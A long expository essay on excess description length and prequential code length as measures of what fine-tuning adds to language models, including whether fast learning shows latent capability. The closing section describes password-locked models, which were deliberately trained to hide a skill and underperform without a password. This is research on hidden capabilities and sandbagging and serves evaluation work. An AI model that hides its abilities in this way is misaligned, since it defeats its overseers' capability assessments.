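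EDL per trainable weight has the same unit as these capacities but measures something different. An adapter can memorize as many random sequences as it can hold and still learn nothing that helps it predict new ones, except which tokens occur in them.

Ordinary fine-tuning does not necessarily fill an adapter, and the amount it stores depends on the training method. Tan and colleagues trained the same adapter in two ways on a task where the model had to read the answer from a personnel record in the question. One was supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model directly on the correct answers. The other was GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The model generated several answers to each question, and training reinforced those that earned a reward for matching the correct answer. The researchers included some training questions about secret codes that appeared only in the answers.

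The model answered all the held-out questions correctly whether it was trained with supervised fine-tuning or GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning stored 92 per cent of the bits in the two-digit secrets and 60 per cent of those in the eight-digit secrets, while GRPO stored none. GRPO can reinforce only answers that the model generates. The model generated 1,536 answers for each two-digit secret that appeared 64 times in the training set, and at most ten of them were right. It never generated any of the eight-digit secrets.

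GRPO does store information about its training data when the model can already produce the right answers. On three-digit addition, supervised fine-tuning and GRPO both reached about 94 per cent accuracy. Using control runs on other additions as a baseline, Tan and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning stored about 193 bits specific to its 2,000 training examples and GRPO about 57. The experiments used synthetic tasks and one small model, but they show that two adapters can perform equally well on new questions while storing very different amounts of information about their training data.

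### Regret and the description length of the weights

Bob can rebuild the finished weights from the labels, so part of Alice's message plausibly describes the weights. Blier and Ollivier argued informally that the code length includes the length of such a description. An obvious candidate for that length is the regret, which is the code length minus the finished model's losses on the same labels. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, the expected regret is at least a particular description length of the weights.

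To define this description length, keep the council's letters and training procedure fixed, and imagine that the labels could have turned out differently. Each possible set of labels leads to a set of final weights, so the probabilities of the labels determine how likely the procedure is to end with any given weights. Call this probability T(weights). A code based on T describes the weights in −log₂ T(weights) bits. If the procedure could have ended with 1,024 equally likely sets of weights, 10 bits are enough to identify one, even if each set contains a billion numbers. When the letters and labels completely determine the outcome of training, the theorem gives

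expected regret ≥ expected value of −log₂ T(weights)

If training also involves random choices, such as the order of the examples, the bound excludes the bits that only record those choices. The remaining bits are the mutual information between the labels and the weights, given the letters, which Harutyunyan and colleagues also use to measure stored bits. Regret is therefore more closely related to storage than EDL is.

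The coin flips show why the theorem needs a condition. The finished model must give the whole set of training labels at least as high a probability as someone who knew the final weights and how the procedure produces them could give it. Yang and colleagues expect this condition to hold when many sets of labels lead to the same weights. It fails when the model fits its training data badly, and can also fail when the weights almost completely identify the labels. Suppose the memorising model has a loss of 0.01 bits on each of its 1,000 training labels. Regret is then 1,000 − 10 = 990 bits, but the weights contain all 1,000 bits of the labels, so regret is slightly too small to be an upper bound.

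Nobody can check the condition directly for a realistic network, because T is too complicated to compute. Yang and colleagues instead test whether regret tracks the generalisation gap, which is the test loss minus the training loss. In an experiment with 540 networks on CIFAR-10, the correlation between the two was 0.92. But some of this correlation follows from the definitions:

regret/n = EDL/n + (test loss − training loss)

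Regret per example includes the gap, so the two would tend to rise together even if regret did not bound any description length. The correlation therefore supports using regret as an indicator of overfitting more than it supports the condition.

Even where the theorem holds, the description length does not show what the weights do. The two small networks both detect whether exactly one of their inputs is 1, but one counts and the other compares. If a training procedure is equally likely to produce either, one bit identifies the result, so both have the same description length. The length also depends on which other labels were possible. If every letter has only one possible department, a given set of letters has only one possible set of labels, and a deterministic training procedure can produce only one set of weights. The description length of those weights is then zero, however complicated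 the network is.

### Rare inputs

EDL averages the test loss over all inputs, so a large improvement on a few of them may barely change the average. Donoway and colleagues show that a rule that saves Δ bits on a fraction π of inputs lowers the average loss by πΔ. Suppose one letter in a hundred is about burial plots, and all such letters go to the parks department. A model that learns this rule may save 3 bits on each of them, but only 0.03 bits per letter on average. The average gain may therefore be small even when the model handles burial letters completely differently than before.

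Donoway and colleagues also conclude that each group of inputs contributes to EDL in proportion to its share of the data. This is true if the average excess loss during training is the same for every group, but a model usually takes longer to learn about a rare group. Suppose the model needs ten burial letters to learn the rule and has an excess loss of 3 bits on each, so the rule contributes 30 bits to EDL. A rule that applied to every letter, saved 3 bits each time and also took ten examples to learn would contribute the same amount. Once the model has learned both rules, their contributions are equal even though the burial rule takes about 1,000 letters to learn instead of ten and its average benefit per letter is a hundred times smaller.

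The calculation goes wrong if the training data contain a higher proportion of the rare letters than the test data. Suppose a model has a loss of 5 bits on each burial letter and 2 bits on every other letter, and the council trains it on 100 burial letters without any effect. The code length is 500 bits. On an ordinary mixture of letters, the test loss is 2.03 bits, so the formula gives 500 − 203 = 297 bits, although the model has learned nothing. To find out what the model has learned about burial letters, the council should measure both the training losses and the test loss on burial letters.

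### Answer formats

A model may also have to learn how the trainers want answers worded. If the council's labels have the form "Please forward this letter to: Roads", Alice has to send the opening words as well as the department. The opening words are the same every time, so the model soon learns to predict them, but the first few labels may take many bits to send.

Suppose that the wording costs 30 bits in total over the first ten letters and nothing after that. The loss on the department falls steadily from 3 bits to zero over 1,000 letters. The contributions to EDL per example are then approximately:

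| Training letters | From the wording | From the department | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.00 | 0.02 | 3.02 |
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.45 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

The information profile falls, rises and falls again. A council that stopped at 100 letters would see only the first fall, which comes from the wording and is unrelated to how well the model can sort letters. Donoway and colleagues describe this effect with a similar simplified model of learning. They recommend either counting only the losses on the answer tokens or teaching the format separately beforehand. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* acknowledges that epiplexity has a similar limitation, because it measures structure in data whether or not that structure is relevant to a particular task.

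Removing the opening words may not be enough, because the model may still have to learn that the council writes "Roads" and not "Highways". Learning which answers are possible can make EDL positive even when the labels are random. In Tan and colleagues' experiments, the small pretrained model initially needed an average of 1,165 bits to encode a random sequence, because its probabilities reflected ordinary English text. If it learned only that the 2,048 tokens were equally likely, it would need 704 bits, saving an average of 461 bits per new sequence.

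The EDL of a training run with shuffled labels is also a rough estimate of how much of the original EDL came from learning the format. Shuffling keeps the wording and frequency of the labels but breaks their connection with the letters. The estimate assumes that training stops before the model starts to memorise.

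## Predictive improvement, knowledge and understanding

Donoway and colleagues state that EDL "is not a semantic measure of knowledge or understanding". A large EDL means that fine-tuning has greatly improved a model's predictions. The improvement may come from understanding the task, or from pattern matching, memorisation or exploiting statistical regularities. A model may predict labels correctly without any meaningful representation of the concepts behind them, and two models with similar EDL may have very different representations.

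Memorisation can raise EDL only if the memorised items come up again in new data. For example, a model that memorises which department looks after each of the town's 600 streets will predict new labels better, because residents keep writing about the same streets.

The warning is easy to lose sight of, because the same paper describes EDL as a measure of the structure that fine-tuning "writes into a model's parameters". From that description, three premises seem to lead to a conclusion about knowledge:

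1. Fine-tuning improved the model's predictions about the council's letters.
2. To predict better, the model must have gained information about the council's services.
3. Anything that has information about a subject knows something about it.

The conclusion would be that the model now knows more about the council's services.

A positive EDL supports the first premise, apart from sampling error, because it means that the finished model predicts new labels better than it did on average during training. The second premise is true if "information about" means statistical dependence, because the model's probabilities now vary with features of the letters that correlate with the departments, which in turn correlate with the services. But a barometer also has information about tomorrow's rain in this sense, and it doesn't know anything about rain, so the third premise is false under this meaning.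 The third premise becomes plausible only if "information" means something closer to what a person learns from a weather forecast, and better predictions alone do not show that a model has gained that kind of information. The argument fails because "information" changes its meaning between the second premise and the third.

### Statistical and semantic information

Claude Shannon deliberately chose the weaker sense in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948). He treated a message as a choice from a set of possible messages and measured only how improbable the choice was. A telegraph designer needs to know how many different messages the line must carry and how often each occurs, but not what they mean. Log loss, code length and EDL all take the same approach.

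Several philosophers and scientists have since tried to define a stronger, semantic kind of information. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap, in *Semantic Information* (1953), defined the content of a sentence as the possible states of the world it rules out. Suppose a letter could belong to any of the council's eight departments, and we give each possibility equal weight. "This letter is for roads or housing" leaves two possibilities open, so it carries −log₂(2/8) = 2 bits. "This letter is for roads" carries 3 bits, and so does "This letter is for parks". The last two sentences carry the same amount of information but have different contents, because they rule out different possibilities.

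Their theory therefore specifies a proposition as well as a number of bits, and the number alone does not identify the proposition. A false sentence can carry as many bits as a true one, and a contradiction carries infinitely many because it rules out everything.

Fred Dretske did require truth. In *Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1981), a signal carries the information that a letter is for the roads department only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, makes this certain, and only if the connection is lawful, not coincidental. Knowledge is then a belief caused by such information. This is much more demanding than prediction. If a model gives the roads department a probability of 0.99 and is right 99 times in 100, its loss is very low, but its output does not carry the information that any particular letter is for roads. Even certainty would not be enough,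 because knowledge also requires a belief caused by the information.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, define semantic information as the statistical information that a system has about its environment and needs to continue to exist. To measure it, they compare what normally happens to the system with what would happen if its correlations with its environment were scrambled. They express a system's "degree of existence" as the negative entropy of its states, which is high while the system stays within a small range of states and falls when it disintegrates.

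One of their examples is a bird that hides food in a forest and remembers where. If we moved many such birds to random forests, more of them would starve within a year, so the information in their memories has a high value. If we swapped rocks between fields, the rocks would last just as long. The amount of semantic information is the least statistical information that a system could keep without becoming less likely to survive. If the bird's memory also recorded the pattern of the clouds on the day it hid the food, those bits would not count as semantic information.

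We can apply the same test to fine-tuned models by imagining that many councils swap theirs at random. The models would sort letters badly, but their files would still be intact an hour later, so on this timescale the models resemble the rocks. The result might differ over a year if councils deleted models that performed badly. Kolchinsky and Wolpert accept that their measure depends on the timescale, the initial probabilities and where the researcher draws the boundary around the system. EDL does not depend on what the councils do with their models afterwards.

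Fine-tuned models qualify more easily as having semantic information under two rival definitions. One counts information as semantic if it helps a system achieve a goal that someone has assigned to it. If that goal is accurate prediction, a fall in test loss would reflect a gain in semantic information. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that such information has meaning for the scientist who assigned the goal, not for the system itself.

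The other definition, teleosemantics, is based on a system's history. A small dark spot in a frog's visual field refers to a fly because natural selection favoured frogs that snapped at such spots, which were usually flies. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, report an argument by Mollo and Millière that training is also a form of selection and can give an internal state the function of representing something. To apply this to the council's model, a researcher would have to identify an internal state and show that training preserved it because it correlated with, say, letters about road repairs. A sum of losses can't show this because it doesn't identify any internal state.

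### Swapping the names of the labels

A learner simple enough to calculate by hand can show that EDL does not depend on meaning. Suppose every letter contains either "pothole" or "tree", and only two departments, Roads and Parks, answer letters. For each word, the learner counts how many letters containing it each department has answered. It then gives each department the probability (its count + 1)/(total count for that word + 2).

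| Letter | Word | Label | Probability of the label | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pothole | Roads | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 2 | pothole | Roads | 2/3 | 0.58 |
| 3 | tree | Parks | 1/2 | 1.00 |
| 4 | pothole | Roads | 3/4 | 0.42 |

The code length is 3 bits. If new letters follow the same rule and three quarters of them mention potholes, the finished learner's test loss is about 0.388 bits, so EDL is 3 − 1.55 = 1.45 bits.

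If we swap the names "Roads" and "Parks" throughout the training and test data, the learner adds to the count for Parks whenever it previously added to the count for Roads, and vice versa. Every probability in the table stays the same, and EDL is still 1.45 bits. But in English, the labels now mean that a different department repairs potholes. EDL therefore cannot depend on what the names mean.

The same holds for any learner that has no preference among label names. If σ stands for the swap, the condition is

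p(σ(label) | letter, earlier data with names swapped) = p(label | letter, earlier data)

Every pre-update loss and the test loss are then unchanged, so code length and EDL are unchanged too, as is SDL for a given target. The condition covers all of learning, not just the first prediction, because a model could start with equal probabilities for both departments and still learn the usual names faster than the swapped ones. For a classifier with random starting weights, the condition normally holds on average over those weights, because exchanging the starting weights of two outputs along with their names leaves every loss unchanged, and both arrangements of the weights are equally likely.

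Unlike shuffling the labels, swapping their names keeps the connection between letters and departments. The swap shows only that EDL would be the same if the names meant something else. It does not show that the learner is ignorant of the subject, since a learner may distinguish letters about potholes from letters about trees very well, whatever the departments are called.

A pretrained language model does not satisfy the condition, because its training text contained many sentences about potholes in roads and trees in parks. Suppose it initially gives the usual department a probability of 0.9. The first label then takes 0.15 bits to send with the usual names and 3.3 bits with the names swapped.

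Suppose also that after 100 letters the code length is 7 bits with the usual names and 45 with the swapped names, and that both runs end with a test loss of 0.05 bits per letter. EDL is then 2 bits for the usual names and 40 for the swapped ones. The 38-bit difference shows that the names affected this model's learning. Pretraining had connected the word "Roads" with letters about potholes, and fine-tuning on the swapped names had to override this connection.

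The model may connect "pothole" with "road" simply because the words occurred near each other in the training text, or it may have something like a concept of road maintenance. Either would make the usual names easier to learn, so we cannot tell from the difference what the connection consists of. The larger EDL also comes from the run whose labels misstate who repairs the roads, so a higher value cannot mean that a model has learned more truths about the council.

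Swapping the names can lengthen the code even if the model connects neither name with the letters' contents. This will happen if most letters belong to Roads and the model finds the word "Roads" more probable than "Parks" whatever the letter says. Using equal numbers of letters for the two departments removes this effect on the first predictions. The council could also train a third copy with neutral names, such as A and B. If the code were shorter with the usual names than with neutral ones, and longer with the swapped names, this would suggest that the same connection between names and contents helped in the first case and hindered in the second.

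### Two clerks

A learner can have a high EDL with no grasp of the subject, or a low EDL with an excellent grasp. Suppose 1,000 of the council's letters are in Welsh and two clerks learn to sort them. The first clerk cannot read Welsh and learns which strings of characters go with which department. The second reads Welsh fluently and already knows roughly what each department does. For each letter, both clerks assign a probability to each of the eight departments before seeing the correct label, and both improve steadily.

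| Clerk | Initial loss | Average loss while learning | Final test loss | EDL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cannot read Welsh | 3.0 | 1.6 | 0.2 | 1,400 bits |
| Reads Welsh | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 50 bits |

By the end, both clerks predict the departments equally well, but the first clerk, who cannot read the letters, has an EDL 28 times as large. If we asked whether a resident was reporting a pothole or thanking the council for repairing one, only the second clerk could reliably tell us. The EDL values are correct, because the first clerk had much more to learn about sorting these letters. But it would be a mistake to treat the first clerk's 1,400 bits about which strings go with which departments as knowledge of Welsh.

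The second clerk is an example of a case Donoway and colleagues mention, in which a model understands a subject deeply but has a low EDL because its understanding was already evident before fine-tuning. *Agentic System as Compressor* (2026) makes the same point about code lengths in general. A short message can describe something that contains a lot of information if the receiver already has most of that information.

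A third clerk who started with a loss of 3 bits per letter and never improved would also have a low EDL, but the high initial loss would distinguish this clerk from the fluent reader. Donoway and colleagues say that a low EDL in elicitation indicates a capability that was "largely manifest" beforehand. This description fits the fluent reader but not a latent capability, for which the loss would start high and fall quickly.

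A mismatch between training and test data, which inflated EDL for the burial letters, can also hide competence. Suppose the fluent reader trains on letters, but we measure the final loss on transcripts of telephone calls and get 0.5 bits. The code length is still 250 bits, so the formula gives 250 − 500 = −250 bits, although the reader's Welsh is as good as ever. A council could create such a mismatch without noticing if it reorganised its departments and then used last year's test set.

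### Could compression amount to understanding?

Many researchers think that prediction and understanding are more closely connected than the example of the two clerks suggests. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories about language models, calls it a prevailing view that effective compression can give rise to intelligence. The idea is older than these models, and *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) traces it through Mahoney's 1999 proposal to use text compression as a test of intelligence and through the Hutter Prize, a competition to compress Wikipedia. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin summed it up as "comprehension is compression", and the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld defended an account of understanding as compression in 2018.

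Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, illustrated the idea with a detective story. Suppose a model has to predict the murderer's name when the detective reveals it. To give the right name a high probability, the model has to keep track of the clues, the lies and the motives, because knowing which names are common in such stories helps little. Text reflects the world that people write about, so on this view a model that predicts text well enough must have captured how that world works.

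Two findings are often cited in support. *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), by Delétang and colleagues, showed that any predictive model can serve as a compressor and vice versa. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024), by Huang and colleagues, used pretrained models to compress text from outside sources and found a nearly linear relationship between how well the models compressed it and how well they scored on tests of knowledge, common sense, coding and mathematics.

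The first finding needs a restriction, at least for models and compressors that must run in a reasonable time. *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression* (2026) shows that good language models are equivalent to good compressors of a particular kind, called monotone. The restriction is necessary if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most cryptographers believe they exist. Without the restriction, a file can be easy to compress but hard to predict. For example, suppose a file contains a long, random-looking text followed by the short key that generated it. A compressor that sees the whole file can keep only the key, but a language model that reads from left to right reaches the text first and cannot predict it. Prequential coding is unaffected because it starts from a predictive model and sends the labels in order.

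The second finding is a correlation between two kinds of behaviour. It supports using compression to forecast test scores, but the two sides disagree about whether high scores require understanding.

Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give a more careful account of the connection in *Why We Care About Understanding*. They compare Johannes Kepler, who replaced two decades of the astronomer Tycho Brahe's planetary observations with three laws, with a hypothetical stenographer who rewrites the same records in shorthand. Both compress the records, but only Kepler's laws help anyone predict where Venus will be next month. The shorthand also depends on real patterns, just as a program that makes .zip files depends on repeated strings, but these patterns are in the notation, not in the motion of the planets. Queloz and Beckmann conclude that "compression alone underdetermines what is understood".

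In their view, a system understands a domain if it has an internal model of how the domain's parts are related, and this model helps it predict and compress data from the domain. Compression is therefore a consequence of understanding rather than understanding itself. They think a system that has captured English grammar understands something deeper than one that counts which words follow which, even if neither has captured anything about the world, so they don't dismiss patterns in language as shallow. When a system compresses data successfully, they ask which structure made that possible.

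Kepler's example also contains the best argument for the other side. If shorthand halves every entry, a catalogue of a million entries is still as long as half a million full ones. Kepler's laws can generate any number of positions from a few measurements of each orbit, leaving only small deviations to record. As the catalogue grows, no improvement in shorthand can match the space the laws save. Compressing very varied data very well may therefore require a system to have captured the subject itself.

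The strength of this argument for a fine-tuned model depends on the task. The labels in the council's letters contain only a few bits each, and a shallow method may remove most of them, for example by relying on one of two cues that predict the department equally well. A useful check is to train a simple model, such as one that only counts words, on the same letters. If it reaches a test loss of 0.25 bits, the language model's 0.2 is weak evidence of anything deeper. If it cannot get below 2 bits, the language model must be using something that the word counts miss, although this may not be the subject of the letters.

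Even if compression were understanding, a high EDL would not be a sign of it. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) reports a 2023 talk in which Rae argued that compression and intelligence are the same thing. He proposed measuring compression by the area under a model's loss curve as it learns to predict the next token. This area is essentially the prequential code length, and a smaller area means better compression. In the example of the two clerks, the fluent reader needed 250 bits for the 1,000 labels and the other clerk needed 1,600, so the fluent reader ranks higher on Rae's measure. EDL subtracts 200 bits from both totals, so reading a higher EDL as more understanding would rank the other clerk higher. A supporter of Rae's view should look for short codes and low losses on a wide range of text.

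### Grounding and internal organisation

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a model cannot come to understand language just by getting better at predicting text. Their 2020 paper *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding) defines meaning as a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, which usually concerns something outside language. A system that learns from expressions alone has access to only one side of this relation.

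Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who message each other through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages and starts to answer in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk well. Then a bear attacks the other islander, who asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. The octopus cannot work out a useful answer because it has never connected the words "bear" and "stick" with any objects.

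Bender and Koller allow that a system might learn meaning if its training connected words with something else, such as images or actions, so they would want to know what a model learned from. Whether training data have this connection depends on their origin, which EDL does not measure. A model could have the same losses on labels from people who had inspected the roads as on labels from people who had only read about them.

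Other philosophers reject the premise. Inferentialists hold that a concept's meaning lies largely in its connections with other concepts. For example, grasping the concept of a bachelor requires connecting it with being a man and being unmarried. A system could learn many such connections from text alone.

Beckmann and Queloz develop this line of thought in the 2025 paper by looking for understanding in a model's internal organisation. They distinguish three kinds of understanding, each with its own evidence. Conceptual understanding requires an internal state that unites different descriptions of the same thing. This state should respond to the thing under many descriptions, respond most strongly to that thing alone, and affect what the model does. In Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers found a pattern of activity that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages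 and in images. When they fixed this pattern at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge.

The second kind, understanding the state of the world, requires an internal record of facts. The clearest example is Othello-GPT, a small model that learned to continue games of Othello from lists of moves, without being told about the board or the rules. Researchers found a record of the current position in the model's internal activity. When they changed the record of a single disc, the model proposed moves that were legal only on the altered board. The third kind, principled understanding, requires a compact procedure that replaces many memorised cases. For example, a small network developed such a procedure for adding numbers on a 113-hour clock.

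For the council's model, this approach would mean looking for a state that is active when residents request road repairs, however they word the request. The state should stay inactive when "Road" is only part of someone's address, and changing it should change the department the model chooses. A model with a test loss of 0.2 bits may or may not have such a state.

Beckmann and Queloz warn that finding a unifying mechanism would not settle whether a model understands, because language models usually apply many mechanisms of very different quality to the same task at once. They call this a "motley mix" and argue that even when a model succeeds broadly, its behaviour cannot show whether it relies on a few unifying mechanisms or many shallow ones. They cite a study of logical arguments in which researchers found a circuit that correctly processed an argument's form, but other mechanisms that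 responded to its content could overwhelm that circuit. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument when its premises were implausible, such as the claim that all vegetations are institutions.

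## Whether fast learning shows that a capability was already there

A sum of losses might show what a model could already do, even if it cannot show what the model understands. Donoway and colleagues propose using EDL this way. When fine-tuning elicits a capability, they expect EDL per example to fall steadily as the dataset grows, and total EDL to be small compared with the improvement in the model's predictions. When fine-tuning teaches a capability, they expect EDL per example to rise at first and the total to be large. A researcher who finds that a model needed only a few bits would conclude that the capability was latent. This infers something about the inside of the model from its losses, and whether the inference is sound depends on what else can make learning fast.

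### Learning item by item

The rising profile comes from the coupon collector's problem, a puzzle about how many packets of cereal someone must buy to collect all K different coupons. Suppose a task consists of K separate items, and each training example concerns one of them, chosen at random. The model's loss on an item is D bits above its minimum until the model trains on an example of that item, then drops to the minimum.

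The town's 600 streets fit this description if each letter concerns one street and the model has to learn which of the eight departments looks after it. K is then 600, and D is 3 bits. After n letters, the probability that a given street has not yet come up is about e^(−u), where u = n/K. The model has therefore seen about K(1 − e^(−u)) streets, and Alice has sent D extra bits once for each of them:

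excess code length = K D (1 − e^(−u))

The finished model still has D extra bits of loss whenever a new letter concerns a street it has not seen. Over n new letters, this adds up to n D e^(−u), which equals K D u e^(−u). Subtracting it from the excess code length gives

EDL = K D [1 − (1 + u) e^(−u)]

| Training letters | Streets seen | EDL in bits | EDL per letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 57 | 8 | 0.14 |
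| 600 | 379 | 476 | 0.79 |
| 1,076 | 500 | 963 | 0.90 |
| 3,838 | 599 | 1,778 | 0.46 |
| 6,000 | 600 | 1,799 | 0.30 |

With 60 letters, the model has learned about 57 streets, but most new letters concern streets it hasn't learned, so its test loss has barely fallen and EDL is small. At this stage, EDL is roughly D n²/(2K), so doubling the number of letters roughly quadruples it. EDL per letter peaks at about n = 1.79K, where it is 0.298 D. After that, most letters concern streets the model already knows, and EDL per letter falls, approaching K D/n.

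Under Donoway and colleagues' formula, one street in six is still unseen at the peak, although they place the peak near complete coverage. Each additional letter adds D u e^(−u) bits to EDL. This increment is largest at n = K, so EDL grows more slowly after 600 letters and has reached 99 per cent of its final value by n = K ln K, which is 3,838 letters here. Donoway and colleagues state instead that EDL accelerates as n approaches K ln K.

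The formula depends only on K and D, so 600 rules of Welsh grammar, each learned from one example and each saving 3 bits, would produce the same curve as 600 unrelated facts about streets. A profile that rises and then falls is therefore a sign that the model was learning separate items, but it does not show whether those items were facts, rules or parts of a skill.

The formula also assumes that each item is useful on its own, but Donoway and colleagues introduce it for tasks in which a model must see every concept before it can generalise. If the model could not sort any letter until it had seen all 600 streets, EDL would stay at zero until the last street appeared, after about 4,185 letters on average. It would then jump to about 12,600 bits, seven times the total for streets learned one by one, although the final improvement is 3 bits per letter in both cases.

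Elicitation corresponds to a very small K. If the model only has to learn whether the trainers want a number or a description, K is 1. In that case, EDL reaches D bits after the first example and stays there, so EDL per example is D/n, which falls from the start. But any task with few items shows the same pattern, whether or not the model knew them beforehand.

The profile also depends on which dataset sizes the researcher tries. If the council's smallest dataset had 2,000 letters, EDL per letter would be 0.76 bits, then fall to 0.45 with 4,000 letters and 0.22 with 8,000. The council would see the steady fall expected of elicitation, although the model had learned every street from scratch.

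The other sign of elicitation is a small EDL relative to the improvement. EDL is in bits and the improvement is in bits per example, so their ratio is a number of examples. This ratio is 1,800/3 = 600 for the streets, once the model knows them all, and 1 for the single item. Under the proposed test, then, a model that learns from very few examples counts as having already had the capability.

### Two sets of experiments

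*Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* trained a random selection of a model's weights and froze the rest. Training 10 to 100 weights recovered up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95 per cent. As the number of trained weights grew, the share of the gap recovered followed a logistic curve, rising slowly, then steeply, then levelling off. This held for models of different sizes and families, including reasoning models.

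This result supports latency in a way that does not depend on the learning rate. At 32 bits each, 100 weights contain at most 3,200 bits. Alice could send Bob their new values and the random seed that selected them, and Bob could put the values into his copy of the pretrained model. Anything the tuned model can do that does not fit into 3,200 bits must come from pretraining or from the network's design. In practice the limit is probably much lower. Allen-Zhu and Li (2025), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimate that language models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per weight. At that rate, 100 weights could hold a short new rule but not the whole list of streets, since they could store the departments for only about 67 of the town's streets.

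The second set of experiments uses EDL itself. The abstract and lay summary of *Bits That Count* (2026) and a preview in the EDL paper report the main results as ranges rather than for each task. The experiments used Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion weights, Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 14 billion, and a model with 1 billion weights trained on simple stories. The tasks included arithmetic, reading comprehension, science questions and multi-step reasoning. Elicitation took orders of magnitude less information than teaching to reach comparable performance, and in many cases a few bits from a single example produced much of the gain. As expected, the profiles fell for elicitation and rose at first for teaching.

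The researchers also looked for the point where an adapter starts to do worse than full fine-tuning. In elicitation, this happened when EDL exceeded about 0.01 to 0.1 bits per trainable weight, and in teaching, when it exceeded about 1 bit per weight. For the adapter with 65,536 weights described at the beginning, the limits would be roughly 650 to 6,500 bits for elicitation and 65,000 bits for teaching.

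The lower limit is puzzling if we read it as a storage capacity, because the adapters that Tan and colleagues trained on random text stored between 2 and 3.4 bits per weight. The limit may be low because elicited tasks have a small EDL. Suppose that adapters with fewer than 10,000 weights train badly on every task. A task with an EDL of 500 bits would then reach its limit at 0.05 bits per weight, and a task with an EDL of 20,000 bits would reach it at 2. The two limits would differ only because the EDLs differ, so they would not be separate evidence that a capability was latent. Donoway and colleagues list the theoretical basis of these limits as an open question.

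The most informative experiment varies what the model knows in advance. The researchers first taught a model a skill, such as multiplication written in operator notation, and then measured EDL on a related task. The related task had the profile of teaching without this preparation and the profile of elicitation with it, and the preparation lowered the information thresholds by a factor of 10 to 100. Because the researchers supplied the skill themselves, this is good evidence that having a relevant skill reduces the information a model needs to learn the later task.

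But someone who finds a low EDL in an ordinary model has to reason in the opposite direction, from the low EDL to an existing skill. Suppose that 90 per cent of latent capabilities lead to a low EDL, but so do 20 per cent of absent ones. If half the capabilities a researcher tests are latent, one with a low EDL has an 82 per cent chance of having been latent. If only a tenth are latent, the chance is 33 per cent. Teaching a model skills in advance helps to estimate how often latent capabilities lead to a low EDL. To estimate how often absent ones do, researchers would need a broad sample of capabilities that they know to be absent, including ones that are easy to learn.

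### Other reasons for fast learning

Some capabilities that a model lacks are easy to learn because they require little new information. Suppose the council invents an arbitrary code for each of its eight departments, and the model can already identify which department a letter is for. The model then has to learn only eight new facts, at about 3 bits each, so EDL levels off at about 24 bits. No pretraining text contained these codes, yet learning them takes fewer bits than the 30 that the model needed to learn the wording "Please forward this letter to".

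A network's design can also speed up learning. Suppose two untrained networks read 200-word letters. One treats a word the same wherever it occurs, while the other has separate weights for each position. The first can learn from a single example that "pothole" means the roads department, but the second has to learn this again for every position, so K in the coupon collector's formula is 1 for the first and 200 for the second. The first learns far faster because its design suits the task, although neither network started with the rule. Pretraining may give a model similar advantages, such as a tendency to look for a single decisive word, without giving it the particular rule.

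A third possibility is that the model has all the parts of a capability but does not combine them. Suppose a model can translate Welsh and can sort letters written in English, but guesses when asked to sort letters written in Welsh. A few examples may be enough to make it translate each letter and then sort it. Whether it could already sort Welsh letters depends on the definition of a capability. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt gets the model to show it, where a reasonable prompt is one that does not itself supply the capability. Under this definition, the model already had the capability if it could sort Welsh letters when told to translate them first.

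*Mechanistically Analyzing the Effects of Fine-Tuning on Procedurally Defined Tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter, internal definition, which requires that a simple linear calculation can read the correct answer from the activity of one of the model's layers for every relevant input. A model that never computes the department for a Welsh letter fails this test, even if it can translate and sort separately. Donoway and colleagues are closer to the first definition. In an illustration of the profiles, they count it as elicitation when a model has the component skills and gets better at using them.

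The choice of definition makes little difference for some purposes. If 20 examples are enough for a model to show a dangerous capability, the barrier to misuse is low whether the capability was latent or easy to teach, and the amount of data needed measures that barrier directly. The distinction matters more to a developer who has tried to remove dangerous knowledge and wants to know whether it is gone, or to one who wants to know whether users could bring out the capability with a prompt alone.

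### Models with a deliberately hidden skill

One way to test the inference is to fine-tune models that certainly have the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues trained language models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. For example, a model with 7 billion weights could write good programs, but without the password it copied the poor attempts of a model with 1 billion. The researchers then fine-tuned these models without the password to see how much of the hidden performance returned.

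A single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the capability in programming, mathematics and writing critiques of faulty code. Recovery took a few hundred examples on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many subjects, although the model just as certainly had the skill. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that this is because a full written answer provides more information than the letter of a correct option and is harder to memorise.

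Their explanation is a reason to count bits rather than examples. If a model starts with equal probabilities for four options, each answer carries 2 bits, so 300 answers carry 600 bits. A single 200-token program also carries 600 bits if its tokens average 3 bits each. The two kinds of task may therefore have been closer in bits than in examples, though the experiments did not measure code lengths.

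The quality of the demonstrations mattered too. Training on reference critiques of faulty code never made the model as good as it was with the password, but training on critiques from the strong model it had originally learned to imitate brought it very close. Slow or incomplete learning is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent.

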